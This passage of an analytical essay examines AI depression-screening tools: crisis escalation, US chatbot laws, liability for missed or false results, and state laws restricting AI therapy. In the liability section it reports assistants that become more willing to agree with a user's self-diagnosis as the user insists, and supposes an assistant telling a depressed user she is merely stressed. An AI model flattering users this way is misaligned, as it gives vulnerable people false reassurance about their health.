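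*Balancing the Roles of Clinicians and Police in Separating Firearms from People* discusses a US Supreme Court case in which Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that police may enter a home without a warrant if they have an "objectively reasonable basis" for believing that a crisis is under way. His example was a woman who calls 911 to say she is thinking of killing herself and then doesn't answer the door. A risk score that is wrong 98% of the time seems a poor substitute for her call. A message in which someone says what they are about to do is much closer to that call, so a deployer that calls for help should always pass on what the person said, not just a score.

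Emergency services also need a name and a location. In *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People*, staff at British helplines for young people said they sometimes could not send help because the caller had given neither. Two of the helplines recorded personal details that callers mentioned, without their explicit consent, in case staff needed them later. A screening service could collect an address from everyone at the start, but some people would then not mention suicidal thoughts. A clinic already has its patients' addresses and should check them at the start of a remote session. An anonymous app may do better to stay anonymous and tell users that it can't send help.

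Before calling, a trained person should try to speak to the patient and, if there is time, to their chosen contact. The caller should ask for a mental-health crisis team where one exists. A clinic should write down which staff may make the call and what they must have heard first, so that a receptionist does not have to decide alone.

### What the chatbot laws require

American states have begun to require the lower steps for some chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares laws on chatbots that keep users company. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require a provider to have a protocol for detecting statements about suicide or self-harm and referring the user to crisis or mental-health services. Most bar providers without such a protocol from offering the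 chatbot in the state. Some require the provider to publish the protocol, and several extend it to other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence.

Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's law is the most specific, requiring the provider to intervene further, based on clinical best practice, if a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after seeing the crisis resources. Hawaii requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that New York adopted stricter rules for children in October.

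Showing a helpline number would satisfy most of these laws if the detection works. The duty to refer is a sensible minimum because a mistaken referral does little harm, but a provider could meet it with a banner as erratic as the one in ChatGPT Health unless regulators test how often the banner appears. From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they have made, but that figure will not show how many people should have had one and didn't.

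The laws may not cover a clinic's screening tool. All except Hawaii's exempt chatbots that businesses use for certain narrow purposes, and most apply only to programs that seem human and keep up a relationship over time. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader definitions that could include a chatbot that asks the PHQ-9 questions. Whether or not a statute applies, any clinic that uses the questionnaire will receive disclosures of suicidal thoughts. It can adopt Oregon's rule voluntarily, with a named clinician taking over when someone continues to talk about suicide after seeing the helpline number.

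## Working out who is liable for a wrong result

A crisis procedure can't help someone the tool has wrongly cleared, because the tool never alerts a clinician. Ruth, an invented patient, is a 34-year-old bookkeeper with undiagnosed major depression. She tells the tool that she is exhausted and no longer enjoys much, but she talks warmly about her friends and hasn't missed a day of work. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that models may discount symptoms in people like her. The tool finds no sign of depression, nobody looks further, and six weeks later Ruth attempts suicide and survives with a permanent injury.

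Under American and English law, a person harmed by a wrong screening result has two main kinds of claim. For negligence, she must show that someone owed her a duty of care, that they breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. For strict product liability, she must show that a defect in a product caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. No court appears to have ruled on a language model's screening result, so the answers below rest on older law and on lawsuits over chatbots.

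### If a clinician relied on the score

A clinician who treats Ruth owes her a duty of care. The standard is what a reasonably competent clinician in the same field would have done, so a wrong result is not in itself a breach. If the tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 88% and one patient in ten is depressed, only 1.5% of patients who screen negative are depressed. If Ruth came in about a sore knee and said nothing about her mood, a doctor who accepted a negative result was probably not negligent.

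The answer changes if Ruth told the doctor what she told the tool. Loss of interest is one of the two core symptoms of depression, and a competent doctor would ask about it regardless of the score. In a psychiatric clinic where half the patients are depressed, 12% of the patients the same tool clears are depressed, so sending cleared patients home based on the score would be hard to defend.

The clinic is liable for the negligence of its employees, and it can also be negligent itself. Ruth's lawyer would ask whether the clinic had obtained the tool's error rates, checked the cut-off on its own patients and noticed any updates to the tool. A clinic that had kept the score, the version of the tool and the clinician's reasons could answer those questions.

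Causation may be the hardest thing for her to prove. Suppose ten of every 100 patients like her attempt suicide if untreated, and six do so if treated. Treatment would have prevented four of those ten attempts, so there is a 40% chance it would have prevented hers. Courts usually require more than 50%, so she would lose. Some American states award a reduced sum for the loss of a chance of a better outcome, but English courts generally don't in cases of medical injury.

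The developer has probably told clinics that the tool "supports but does not replace clinical judgment". This statement weakens the doctor's defence because it shows that the developer advised against relying on the score alone. It may help the developer under the learned intermediary rule, which usually lets the maker of a prescription drug or device fulfil its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the clinician. Courts could extend the rule to a screening tool used by clinicians, though they developed it for products that only a clinician can prescribe.

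But the warning has to be adequate. A general reminder to use judgment doesn't warn a doctor that the tool misses most depressed people who are still coping at work. The rule would not protect the developer if it knew this and left it out. The rule also covers only failures to warn, so Ruth could still argue that the design was defective.

### Whether ignoring a good tool could become negligent

Clinicians may one day face the opposite complaint, that they failed to use a tool that would have caught Ruth's depression. Professional custom is strong evidence of the standard of care, but courts have sometimes found that a whole trade was too slow to adopt a precaution. In 1932 a US federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for not equipping its tugs with radios that would have warned of a storm, although few tugs then had them.

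The closest medical precedent, *Helling v. Carey* (1974), also concerned screening. The Washington Supreme Court found ophthalmologists negligent for not testing a 32-year-old woman for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test people under 40 and only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court reasoned that the test was simple, inexpensive and harmless. Few courts have followed the decision, and its reasoning applies poorly to depression screening, because more than half of this tool's flags are wrong at 10% prevalence and each one needs a clinician's time.

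A clinician is currently unlikely to be found negligent merely for not having a language model, because there is too little evidence comparing the models with clinical interviews and the PHQ-9 questionnaire is free. The risk is greater for a clinician whose clinic has bought the tool and who dismisses a flag without asking the patient anything, since the flag would be key evidence in a lawsuit that the clinician had been warned.

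Jurors may also be more lenient toward a doctor who followed a machine's advice. In a 2021 experiment, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer described a drug-dosing decision to about 2,000 American adults. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. When the AI had recommended something unusual, rejecting it gave doctors no similar protection. Survey answers may not predict verdicts, but these suggest that a doctor who overrides a tool should write down why.

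### If an app told her directly

Suppose Ruth used a depression-screening app at home, and it told her that she showed no sign of depression. No clinician was involved, so the learned intermediary rule does not apply. The company would also struggle to deny that it owed her a duty, because it invited her to rely on its answer. Her claims would probably be for ordinary negligence and product liability rather than malpractice, since the company is not a licensed professional.

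One wrong result doesn't make the app defective. An app with 88% sensitivity misses 12 of every 100 depressed people when it works as designed. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and for a screening tool the obvious alternative is a lower cut-off. Suppose a lower cut-off raised sensitivity to 95% and reduced specificity from 88% to 75%. Among 10,000 users, 1,000 of them depressed, the app would find 70 more depressed people and wrongly flag 1,170 more people who aren't depressed. That is about 17 extra false alarms for each additional case found, so a jury could reasonably side with the company.

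Ruth has a better argument about the message. The company could easily have told her that the check misses about one depressed person in eight and invited her to see a doctor if she still felt unwell. The company might reply that she would have stayed at home anyway, and it could cite the DISCOVER trial, in which people told of a positive result were no more likely to seek help than people told nothing. But that trial tested correct warnings, mostly on people who already suspected depression. False reassurance may do more harm than a correct warning does good, especially if Ruth had been about to book an appointment.

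The app's terms no doubt state that it is not a medical service and that users accept all risk. American courts often refuse to enforce waivers of liability for injury in essential services such as health care, and in Britain a business can't exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence. A disclaimer may still persuade a jury that Ruth was partly at fault for relying on the result, which would reduce her damages, and an arbitration clause may keep her out of court altogether. A disclaimer protects the company best when it agrees with everything else on the screen. If the app shows "No sign of depression" in large type above "this is not a diagnosis" in small type, it encourages users to rely on the result despite the disclaimer.

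### If a general-purpose assistant reassured her

In the third version, Ruth described her month to a general assistant, which replied that she sounded stressed and suggested going to bed earlier. The developer never offered her a depression test, so it can dispute her claim at the outset by denying that it owed her a duty or sold her a product.

Older cases make a wrong answer hard to treat as a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book. It noted that other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them like a compass, and it suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. Product liability therefore seems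 more likely to cover a tool that turns answers into a depression score, which is much like a chart, than a reply about sleep, which is more like the encyclopedia.

Ruth's lawyer would therefore challenge how the company designed the assistant. In Qin and colleagues' test, three popular assistants became more likely to confirm ADHD as users grew more convinced, without any new evidence. If Ruth kept insisting that it was only stress and the assistant eventually agreed, she could argue that its tendency to agree is a design flaw, like a car's tendency to roll over. The company would also struggle to argue that her conversation was unforeseeable, since OpenAI itself has estimated that over a million people a week discuss possible suicidal plans with ChatGPT.

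A patient suing over a wrong result would have a full transcript, which patients rarely have of a doctor's appointment. She would still need to prove that a better reply would have changed the outcome, and a friend might have given her the same advice about sleep.

A general notice that the assistant can make mistakes may help the company's defence. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings about errors and partly on the journalist's not having believed the reply. Ruth's case differs because she believed the reply she received, and she would be claiming for an injury rather than for damage to her reputation.

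### What the chatbot lawsuits have decided

None of the current lawsuits is about screening itself, and most have not reached a ruling on whether the company owed a duty of care, whether a chatbot is a product, or whether its output is protected speech. The most informative decision so far came in May 2025, when Judge Anne Conway let most of Megan Garcia's claims against Character Technologies and Google proceed. Garcia sued after the death by suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer, who had begun using Character.AI at 14.

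| Case | Position | Duty | Product | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies (federal court, Florida) | Settled in January 2026, after the ruling of May 2025 | Garcia properly alleged one | Yes, for claims about the app's design | The judge was not prepared to treat the replies as protected speech at that stage |
| Raine v. OpenAI and the cases coordinated with it (state court, San Francisco) | Pending | Disputed | Disputed; OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service | No ruling |
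| Lyons v. OpenAI (federal court, San Francisco) | The judge refused in April 2026 to pause or dismiss it because of a similar state case | No ruling | No ruling | No ruling |
| Suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University (federal court, Florida) | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss them | OpenAI denies a duty to warn | OpenAI denies it | No ruling |

According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Conway treated the app as a product only "so far as plaintiff's claims arise from defects" in it and not from ideas or expressions within it. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes how the court rejected the company's argument that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good. Futurism reports that Conway said the defendants failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are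 speech".

This ruling would help Ruth most against the screening app, because the cut-off, the missing questions and the fixed message are all design choices. It would help her less against the assistant, because her complaint there is partly about the content of a reply. A court would have to decide whether the flattery came from the assistant's design or was the idea that the reply expressed.

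The ruling is also weak authority. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, she dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and the settlement means that no jury or appeals court will review her reasoning in that case. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. His scepticism about the eventual outcome is fair, but a developer that fails to get a case dismissed early has to hand over its internal documents, which alone gives it a strong reason to settle.

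The state cases in San Francisco may be the first to settle whether a chatbot counts as a product. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's death. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. In its answer, OpenAI blamed the 16-year-old's misuse of ChatGPT and cited its terms of use. The court would have to decide whether such misuse was foreseeable, and Ruth's developer would face the same question.

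A judge coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. By December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question. American courts have disagreed on the same question about social media platforms. If courts treat ChatGPT as a service, as OpenAI prefers, the company would avoid the stricter standard that applies to products but could still be liable for negligence.

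Two other suits against OpenAI resemble Ruth's more closely because they are about wrong health advice. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT wrote a schedule for tapering the medicine that kept her alive, and that this amounted to practicing medicine without a license (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The pastor's case is more relevant to false reassurance. His lawyers may also find causation easier to prove than Ruth's would, because doctors can say with some confidence how earlier treatment affects a blood clot.

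States can sue without an injured patient. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies after a state investigator told a chatbot named Emilie about feeling sad and empty. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. The chatbot's profile called it a doctor of psychiatry, and it gave a fake Pennsylvania license number, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*. Alston & Bird (2026) explain that the state relies on its laws governing the practice of medicine. This is the closest case to screening, but the complaint concerns the false credentials. Pennsylvania doesn't have to show that Emilie assessed anyone wrongly, and a screening app that never posed as a doctor would have a good defense against the same complaint.

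The eight states that sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, took another approach, which could apply more easily to screening tools. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, with dangerous medical advice among the examples of harm. A developer that advertises "up to 98%" sensitivity for a set-up that flags nearly everyone could face the same kind of charge, whether or not its tool counts as a product.

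### The duty to warn others

Ruth's family may ask why nobody told them. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist who knows or should know that a patient seriously threatens someone else must take reasonable care to protect that person. Many states have since adopted some version of this duty, while others only permit a warning. But a later California court declined to require therapists to warn relatives about a risk of suicide. A clinician must still take reasonable care to prevent a patient's suicide, which may include calling the family.

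Whether a company owes anything similar is unsettled. OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known what the Florida State gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defense is more convincing for a company that never looks at conversations than for one whose software flags them and whose staff review them. But if courts rewarded companies for not looking, they would discourage detection. A sensible rule would judge every company by what a reasonable developer would detect, and protect those that act carefully on uncertain flags.

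Ruth's wrong clearance still isn't a failure to warn, because the app hadn't detected that she was in danger. The better complaint is that the screening should have included a question about it.

### The new European directive

Ruth would find it easier to bring a claim in the European Union if the tool is new. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. The revised directive counts software as a product, however the maker supplies it, but exempts free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Britain has kept its 1987 Act, which defines a product as goods or electricity and doesn't mention software.

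The directive imposes liability without fault. Ruth has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking account of its foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after sale. Damage includes medically recognized harm to psychological health, so a patient whose untreated depression became much worse could claim without a physical injury.

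Several of its rules would help her with proof:

- If she presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose what it holds, such as test results and the log of her session.
- If the company refuses to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the tool broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, as a depression screen sold without its medical-device certificate might.
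- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, as long as she shows that they are likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. The last one suits language models because nobody can trace which of Ruth's words led to her clearance. But the claimant must still show that a defect was likely and that it likely caused the harm, so the presumption would not help a claim whose main weakness is that treatment had only a 40% chance of helping her.

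She could sue the app's developer and the supplier of the model inside it, since the directive covers makers of defective components. A company that substantially modifies a product already on sale counts as the maker of the modified one. Developers remain responsible for defects caused by updates under their control, and by the lack of updates needed for safety. They can't exclude liability by contract, and a recital states that warnings alone don't make a defective product safe. But they can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

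The general assistant is the difficult case in Europe too. A recital excludes information from the definition of a product. Under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a newspaper was not a defective product although its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A company could argue that a false "you sound stressed" is the same kind of information. Ruth could answer that every reader gets the same printed column, whereas the software generated its reply from her own words. Her argument seems stronger for a fixed screening score than for an open conversation, but neither has been tested in court.

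A clinic that only uses the tool is not its maker, so Ruth's claim against the clinic would depend on national law. The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but abandoned the proposal in 2025.

### When the tool flags the wrong person

Suppose the clinic's tool wrongly flags Daniel as depressed, and his doctor prescribes an antidepressant based on the score alone. If Daniel has undiagnosed bipolar disorder, the drug may trigger mania. The doctor has little defense, because checking for a history of mania is a standard step before diagnosing depression. The developer would point to its warning to clinicians.

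If Daniel loses some sleep and stops the pills after a month, he has been wronged but has suffered too little damage for a lawyer to find the case worth pursuing. The same is true of most people a tool wrongly flags. Missed patients sometimes suffer catastrophic harm and sue, so liability gives developers a reason to lower the cut-off and accept far more false alarms. A court that looked only at Ruth would not consider the 1,170 additional people the lower cut-off would flag. Liability won't balance the interests of the two groups, so the buyer has to consider both.

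If an employer obtained Daniel's score and dismissed him, his strongest claim would be against the employer for disability discrimination. Product liability suits his case poorly because in American law it generally doesn't compensate lost wages without an injury, and the new EU directive also excludes purely financial loss. In Europe he could also seek compensation under the GDPR for unlawful use of his health data.

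The developer of a screening tool may also be liable. Derek Mobley, who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software employers use to sort job applicants, alleging discrimination by disability, race and age. In 2024 a federal judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, but she did not find that the software discriminated. If courts uphold this theory, a developer whose software rejects applicants for employers based on a depression score could share the employers' liability.

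### Who should bear the cost

The FDA's advisory committee discussed accountability in November 2025, after its consumer representative, Melissa Clarkson, complained that it was "kind of mushy" and asked whether it lay with the manufacturer, the clinician or the patient. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the development of the therapy chatbot Therabot at Dartmouth, held developers mainly accountable when a tool is directly harmful. He was hesitant about holding deployers accountable, and said the details would matter if a contractor misused the tool.

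Andrew Trister, the chief medical officer of Verily, a health company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, answered that "it's actually the deployer who carries the risk, not the developer". Jacobson was describing who should be responsible, while Trister was describing who currently is. Trister attributed this to technology developers having nothing like malpractice insurance. Clinicians have such insurance, and patients know who they are, so they are the easiest people to sue.

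Authorization could push even more of the cost onto clinics. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen warned the committee that companies might use it to shield themselves from liability (FDA). US Supreme Court rulings partly support his warning. In 2008 the court held that premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices, blocks most state-law claims that the device was unsafe, though it had ruled in 1996 that the ordinary 510(k) route generally doesn't. The law is less settled for De Novo, the most likely route for a screening chatbot. A deployer that buys an authorized tool therefore can't assume that the developer will be a co-defendant.

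A common principle in the economics of law is to place liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In screening, who that is depends on the error.

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The tool misses more patients than its developer claimed | The developer, by testing it against clinical interviews |
| The cut-off doesn't suit the local patients | The clinic, with a local trial, if the developer has made the cut-off adjustable |
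| An update changes people's results | The company that changed the model, by retesting it and giving notice |
| The score outweighs what the patient said | The clinician, and the clinic that decides how long appointments last |
| An assistant reassures someone it hasn't assessed | The assistant's developer, which can see how common such conversations are |

Making developers liable for every wrong result would therefore make sense only for patient-facing tools, where nobody else can catch the mistake. Speakers at the committee compared these tools with self-driving cars, and Trister noted that companies in that industry currently control almost the whole system. A developer that sells a score to a clinic controls much less. Heavy liability would also hurt small companies most, such as Kintsugi, which ran out of time while trying to prove that its screen worked, and would leave the market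 to firms that can afford the lawsuits.

Shared liability fits the table better. Courts in many places can already divide damages among defendants by fault, but the patient then has to sue several companies and prove what each did wrong. It would be fairer to let the patient recover the full sum from any of them and leave the defendants to divide it among themselves. Some US senators want to make both the makers and the users of advanced models liable for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, though their main concern is cyberattacks.

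Compensation without fault would spare Ruth from proving a defect. The American vaccine programme has worked this way since 1988. A tax on each dose funds it, and a list of recognized injuries simplifies many claims. Missed depression has no such list. Thousands of depressed people come to harm without ever using a screening tool, so a fund would either pay for many harms the tool didn't cause or have to decide causation as a court does. A flat levy would also cost a careless developer no more than a careful one. To charge careless developers more, the levy would have to rise with a tool's error rate, which few developers have measured properly.

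Insurers face the same gap in the data. At 10% prevalence, a tool that finds 88% of depressed people misses 120 of them in every 10,000 patients, while one that finds 28% misses 720. An insurer that charged clinics using the first tool and clinics using the second the same premium would be guessing. Trister wanted such risks included in actuarial models, but until good figures exist, some insurers will exclude AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording that lets them leave generative AI out of general liability policies. A clinic should ask its malpractice insurer to confirm in writing that its policy covers clinicians who use the tool.

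In an indemnity, the developer agrees by contract to pay the clinic's losses if the tool causes them. Trister said that carmakers such as Ford could not yet buy self-driving systems from the companies building them because nobody had settled who would be indemnified, and he expected health systems to have the same trouble. Many software contracts instead cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees, which would cover a tiny part of Ruth's damages. A clinic should ask for an indemnity that covers losses from error rates higher than the developer stated and from unannounced changes to the model. It should also ask for proof that the developer is insured, since an indemnity is worth little if the developer goes out of business.

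## Deciding whether results may enter clinical decisions

A clinic that has settled consent, privacy and insurance must still decide how much a result may influence a patient's care. The options range from banning the tool to always following its results. The table lists six levels of use, from strictest to loosest.

| How the clinic uses results | What this protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
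| Research only: researchers run the tool on volunteers or old records | All errors, because no patient's care depends on a result | No patient benefits, and volunteers may differ from the clinic's patients |
| Hidden until validated: the tool scores the clinic's own patients, but nobody treating them sees the results | Reliance on a tool that fails with local patients | Months of work and many clinical interviews, while correct flags help nobody |
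| Shown after the clinician has recorded a view | A clinician who adopts the tool's answer without thinking | Longer appointments, and no help in planning them |
| Shown before the clinician meets the patient | A clinician who never thinks to ask about a condition | A clinician who stops asking because the score looks reassuring |
| Used to order the waiting list | Long delays for the people the tool flags | Longer delays for the people it misses |
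| Acted on without a clinician | Delays caused by a shortage of staff | Every error reaches a patient |

A clinic can give positive and negative results different weight in its decisions. It might show clinicians every flag before the appointment but never use a negative result as a reason to turn someone away.

Using a screening tool to order the waiting list can harm the people it misses, even though everyone eventually gets an appointment. Suppose 100 people are waiting for a service that sees ten a week, and half of them are depressed. A tool with 88% sensitivity and specificity flags 44 of the depressed people and six others. If the service sees flagged people first, they wait an average of two and a half weeks instead of five, but the six depressed people the tool missed wait an average of seven and a half. The tool also screens only for depression, so it may not flag someone with early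 psychosis who needs help sooner. Keeping some appointments each week for whoever has waited longest would limit the damage.

Some unsupervised actions, such as automatically inviting a patient to book an appointment, are easy to accept. Closing a referral or starting a treatment programme because of a score is much riskier, since the patient may never meet anyone who could notice a mistake.

### The Illinois Act

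The strictest rule in force is the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect on August 1, 2025. Licensed professionals may use AI only for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, and for supplementary support, such as keeping records. They may not allow AI to do any of the following:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
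- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication
- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans, unless the professional reviews and approves them
- "detect emotions or mental states"

Only the clause on recommendations and treatment plans makes an exception for a professional's review. A psychologist who lets a model detect depression therefore breaks the law even if she checks the result against her own interview.

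A professional who wants AI to help with notes from a recorded or transcribed session must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose, and get the client's written consent, which the client can later withdraw. Consent doesn't lift the four bans, so the Act protects patients partly by limiting their autonomy. For example, a client who wants her therapist to see a depression score from their sessions can't authorize it.

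After a hearing, the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act gives individuals no right to sue (Moen, 2026, *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots*).

The four bans apply to psychologists, social workers, counselors, marriage and family therapists, certain addiction counselors, music therapists, advanced practice psychiatric nurses, and any other professional the state authorizes to provide therapy, "except for a physician". The bans therefore do not cover psychiatrists or family doctors. This is a large gap, because family doctors are often the first to screen for depression and prescribe for it. Read literally, the Act also seems to forbid physicians to provide psychotherapy, since it reserves therapy for licensed professionals and leaves physicians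 out of that group. The legislature more likely meant to leave physicians to their own licensing law.

The Act never mentions screening, and no court seems to have interpreted it, so the answers in this table are partly guesswork.

| Use | Psychologist, counselor or social worker | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software adds up a written PHQ-9 | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| A chatbot asks the PHQ-9 questions and scores the answers | Probably banned | Outside the four bans |
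| A model reads a session transcript and gives a depression score | Banned | Outside the four bans |
| The patient consults a chatbot independently | Allowed | Allowed |

Illinois law defines artificial intelligence as a system that infers from its input how to produce a result, and a program that adds nine numbers hardly fits that definition. If a language model adds up the scores on a completed form, the clinic could call that record keeping, because the patient has already reported the symptoms. A regulator might reply that the label "moderate depression" describes a mental state the model detected. A clinic can avoid this dispute by using ordinary software to add the scores and having the clinician choose the label.

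A chatbot that conducts the questionnaire, as HopeBot does, raises a second problem. Under the Act, therapeutic communication includes direct interaction with clients to understand their "thoughts, emotions, or experiences", and asking the nine questions is such an interaction.

The transcript-based score is the clearest case. The Act lets professionals use AI to analyze anonymized data for trends, subject to their review, but a score for a particular client is not anonymized, and its purpose is to detect a mental state.

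Patients don't violate the Act by asking a chatbot whether they are depressed, because it restricts people and companies that provide, advertise or offer therapy. A psychologist may presumably discuss an answer that a client brings in, but asking the client to run a depression check on ChatGPT and report the result comes much closer to letting AI do the detecting. A company that sells an app for diagnosing depression in Illinois also risks violating the Act, which counts services that diagnose mental illness as therapy. The makers of general assistants can probably rely on the exception for self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy.

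### Other states

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Moen's October list has six states. It includes Utah and omits Colorado and Maine, partly because Moen counted only laws available from an official source. *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) names Colorado and Maine among the states that followed Illinois, Nevada and Utah, the first three. The laws restrict very different things, so what each one says matters more than how many there are.

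Nevada's law, in force since July 2025, is the closest to Illinois's in its effect on screening. It bars companies from offering AI built specifically to deliver services that would count as professional mental-health care if a person provided them. Clinicians may not use AI in direct care, and schools may not use it as a counselor, psychologist or social worker. A chatbot that interviews pupils and reports which ones seem depressed does part of a school psychologist's job, so a Nevada school that bought one would be taking a legal risk. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation.

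According to Moen, Rhode Island's law, in force since June 22, 2026, follows the Illinois structure almost word for word. But Moen's summary of its limits on clinicians mentions only therapeutic decisions and treatment plans. If the law lacks the Illinois clause on mental states, a counselor in Providence may be able to use a transcript-based score that a counselor in Chicago can't, so a Rhode Island clinic should have a lawyer check the statute. Vermont also passed its own version in June 2026.

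Tennessee only bans advertising that an AI system is, or can act as, a qualified mental-health professional. The penalty is $5,000, and consumers can sue. A Tennessee psychologist could use a model to score every session without violating this law. Utah permits mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI before first use, after a user has been away for seven days, and whenever a user asks. A company that files a safety policy with the state gains a defense if the state accuses it of a violation.

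### California's SB 903

California nearly adopted a rule written with screening in mind. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1 in final votes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026.

The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) defined triage or screening as assessing someone's concerns and symptoms to determine how urgently they need psychotherapy and of what kind. AI could triage or screen people, detect mental states or generate assessment results only with "review and approval by a licensed professional". The list of professionals included psychiatrists, so the bill would also have closed part of the gap in the Illinois Act.

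The bill also treated the PHQ-9 sensibly. Without prior approval, AI could ask the questions, add up the score by the standard rules and send it to a licensed professional, as long as it did not use the score to advise the patient or judge how urgent the case was. HopeBot would have needed changes to qualify, because it gives users a severity label and advice. A chatbot could also suggest that someone who described serious problems talk to a professional.

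Under other provisions, patients who refused to let AI record or transcribe their sessions or screening would have kept their rights to care. An employer that required a tool would have had to ensure that its use complied with the law, and clinicians would not have faced discipline for features beyond their control.

Some of those the bill would have affected wanted it changed. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) took a position of "support if amended". The board, which licenses therapists and social workers, wanted the bill to require written consent instead of accepting a spoken agreement. It also could not tell which licensing board would act against a chatbot that claimed no particular profession. The final version left such cases to the director of the state's consumer affairs department. According to the California Hospital Association's *2026 senate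 appropriations committee suspense file outcomes* (2026), the hospitals' position in the spring was to oppose the bill unless legislators amended it.

On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which addressed protection for clinicians who override decision software and responsibility when they follow it. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, points out that he signed AB 1979, so the law leaves professional judgment with clinicians but does not protect them when they disagree with an algorithm. Clinicians who expect trouble for overruling a score have another reason to accept it.

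Some California laws still apply to screening. Since January 2026, AI systems there may not imply that their care or assessments come from a licensed person. Clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical information must include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human, so an automated message giving screening results would need both.

### The case for restriction

The first argument for a strict rule is that nobody has shown how accurate the tools are in ordinary use. The evidence for the strongest recent models comes mostly from simulated patients. A ban on unproven tools puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can pay for a proper study. Without a ban, each clinic has to find out for itself how accurate a tool is, and its patients are exposed to any errors in the meantime.

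Unequal errors strengthen this argument. In McCalla's fictional eating-disorder cases, models gave different diagnoses for identical symptoms depending on the patient's race. A biased model can repeat the same error in thousands of practices, while a biased clinician affects only one. The clinics may never notice, because the patients the model misses don't come back to complain.

It is also unclear who is liable when a model's mistake harms a patient. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 903, argued in a fact sheet, which the board quotes, that AI doesn't carry "the legal or ethical responsibilities of a licensed professional". A patient can report a careless psychologist to a licensing board, which can take away the license, but no equivalent process exists for a model.

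The fourth argument for restriction is that review by a clinician is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Supporters of looser rules usually answer the first three arguments by promising that a clinician will review every result.

### Whether clinicians catch wrong results

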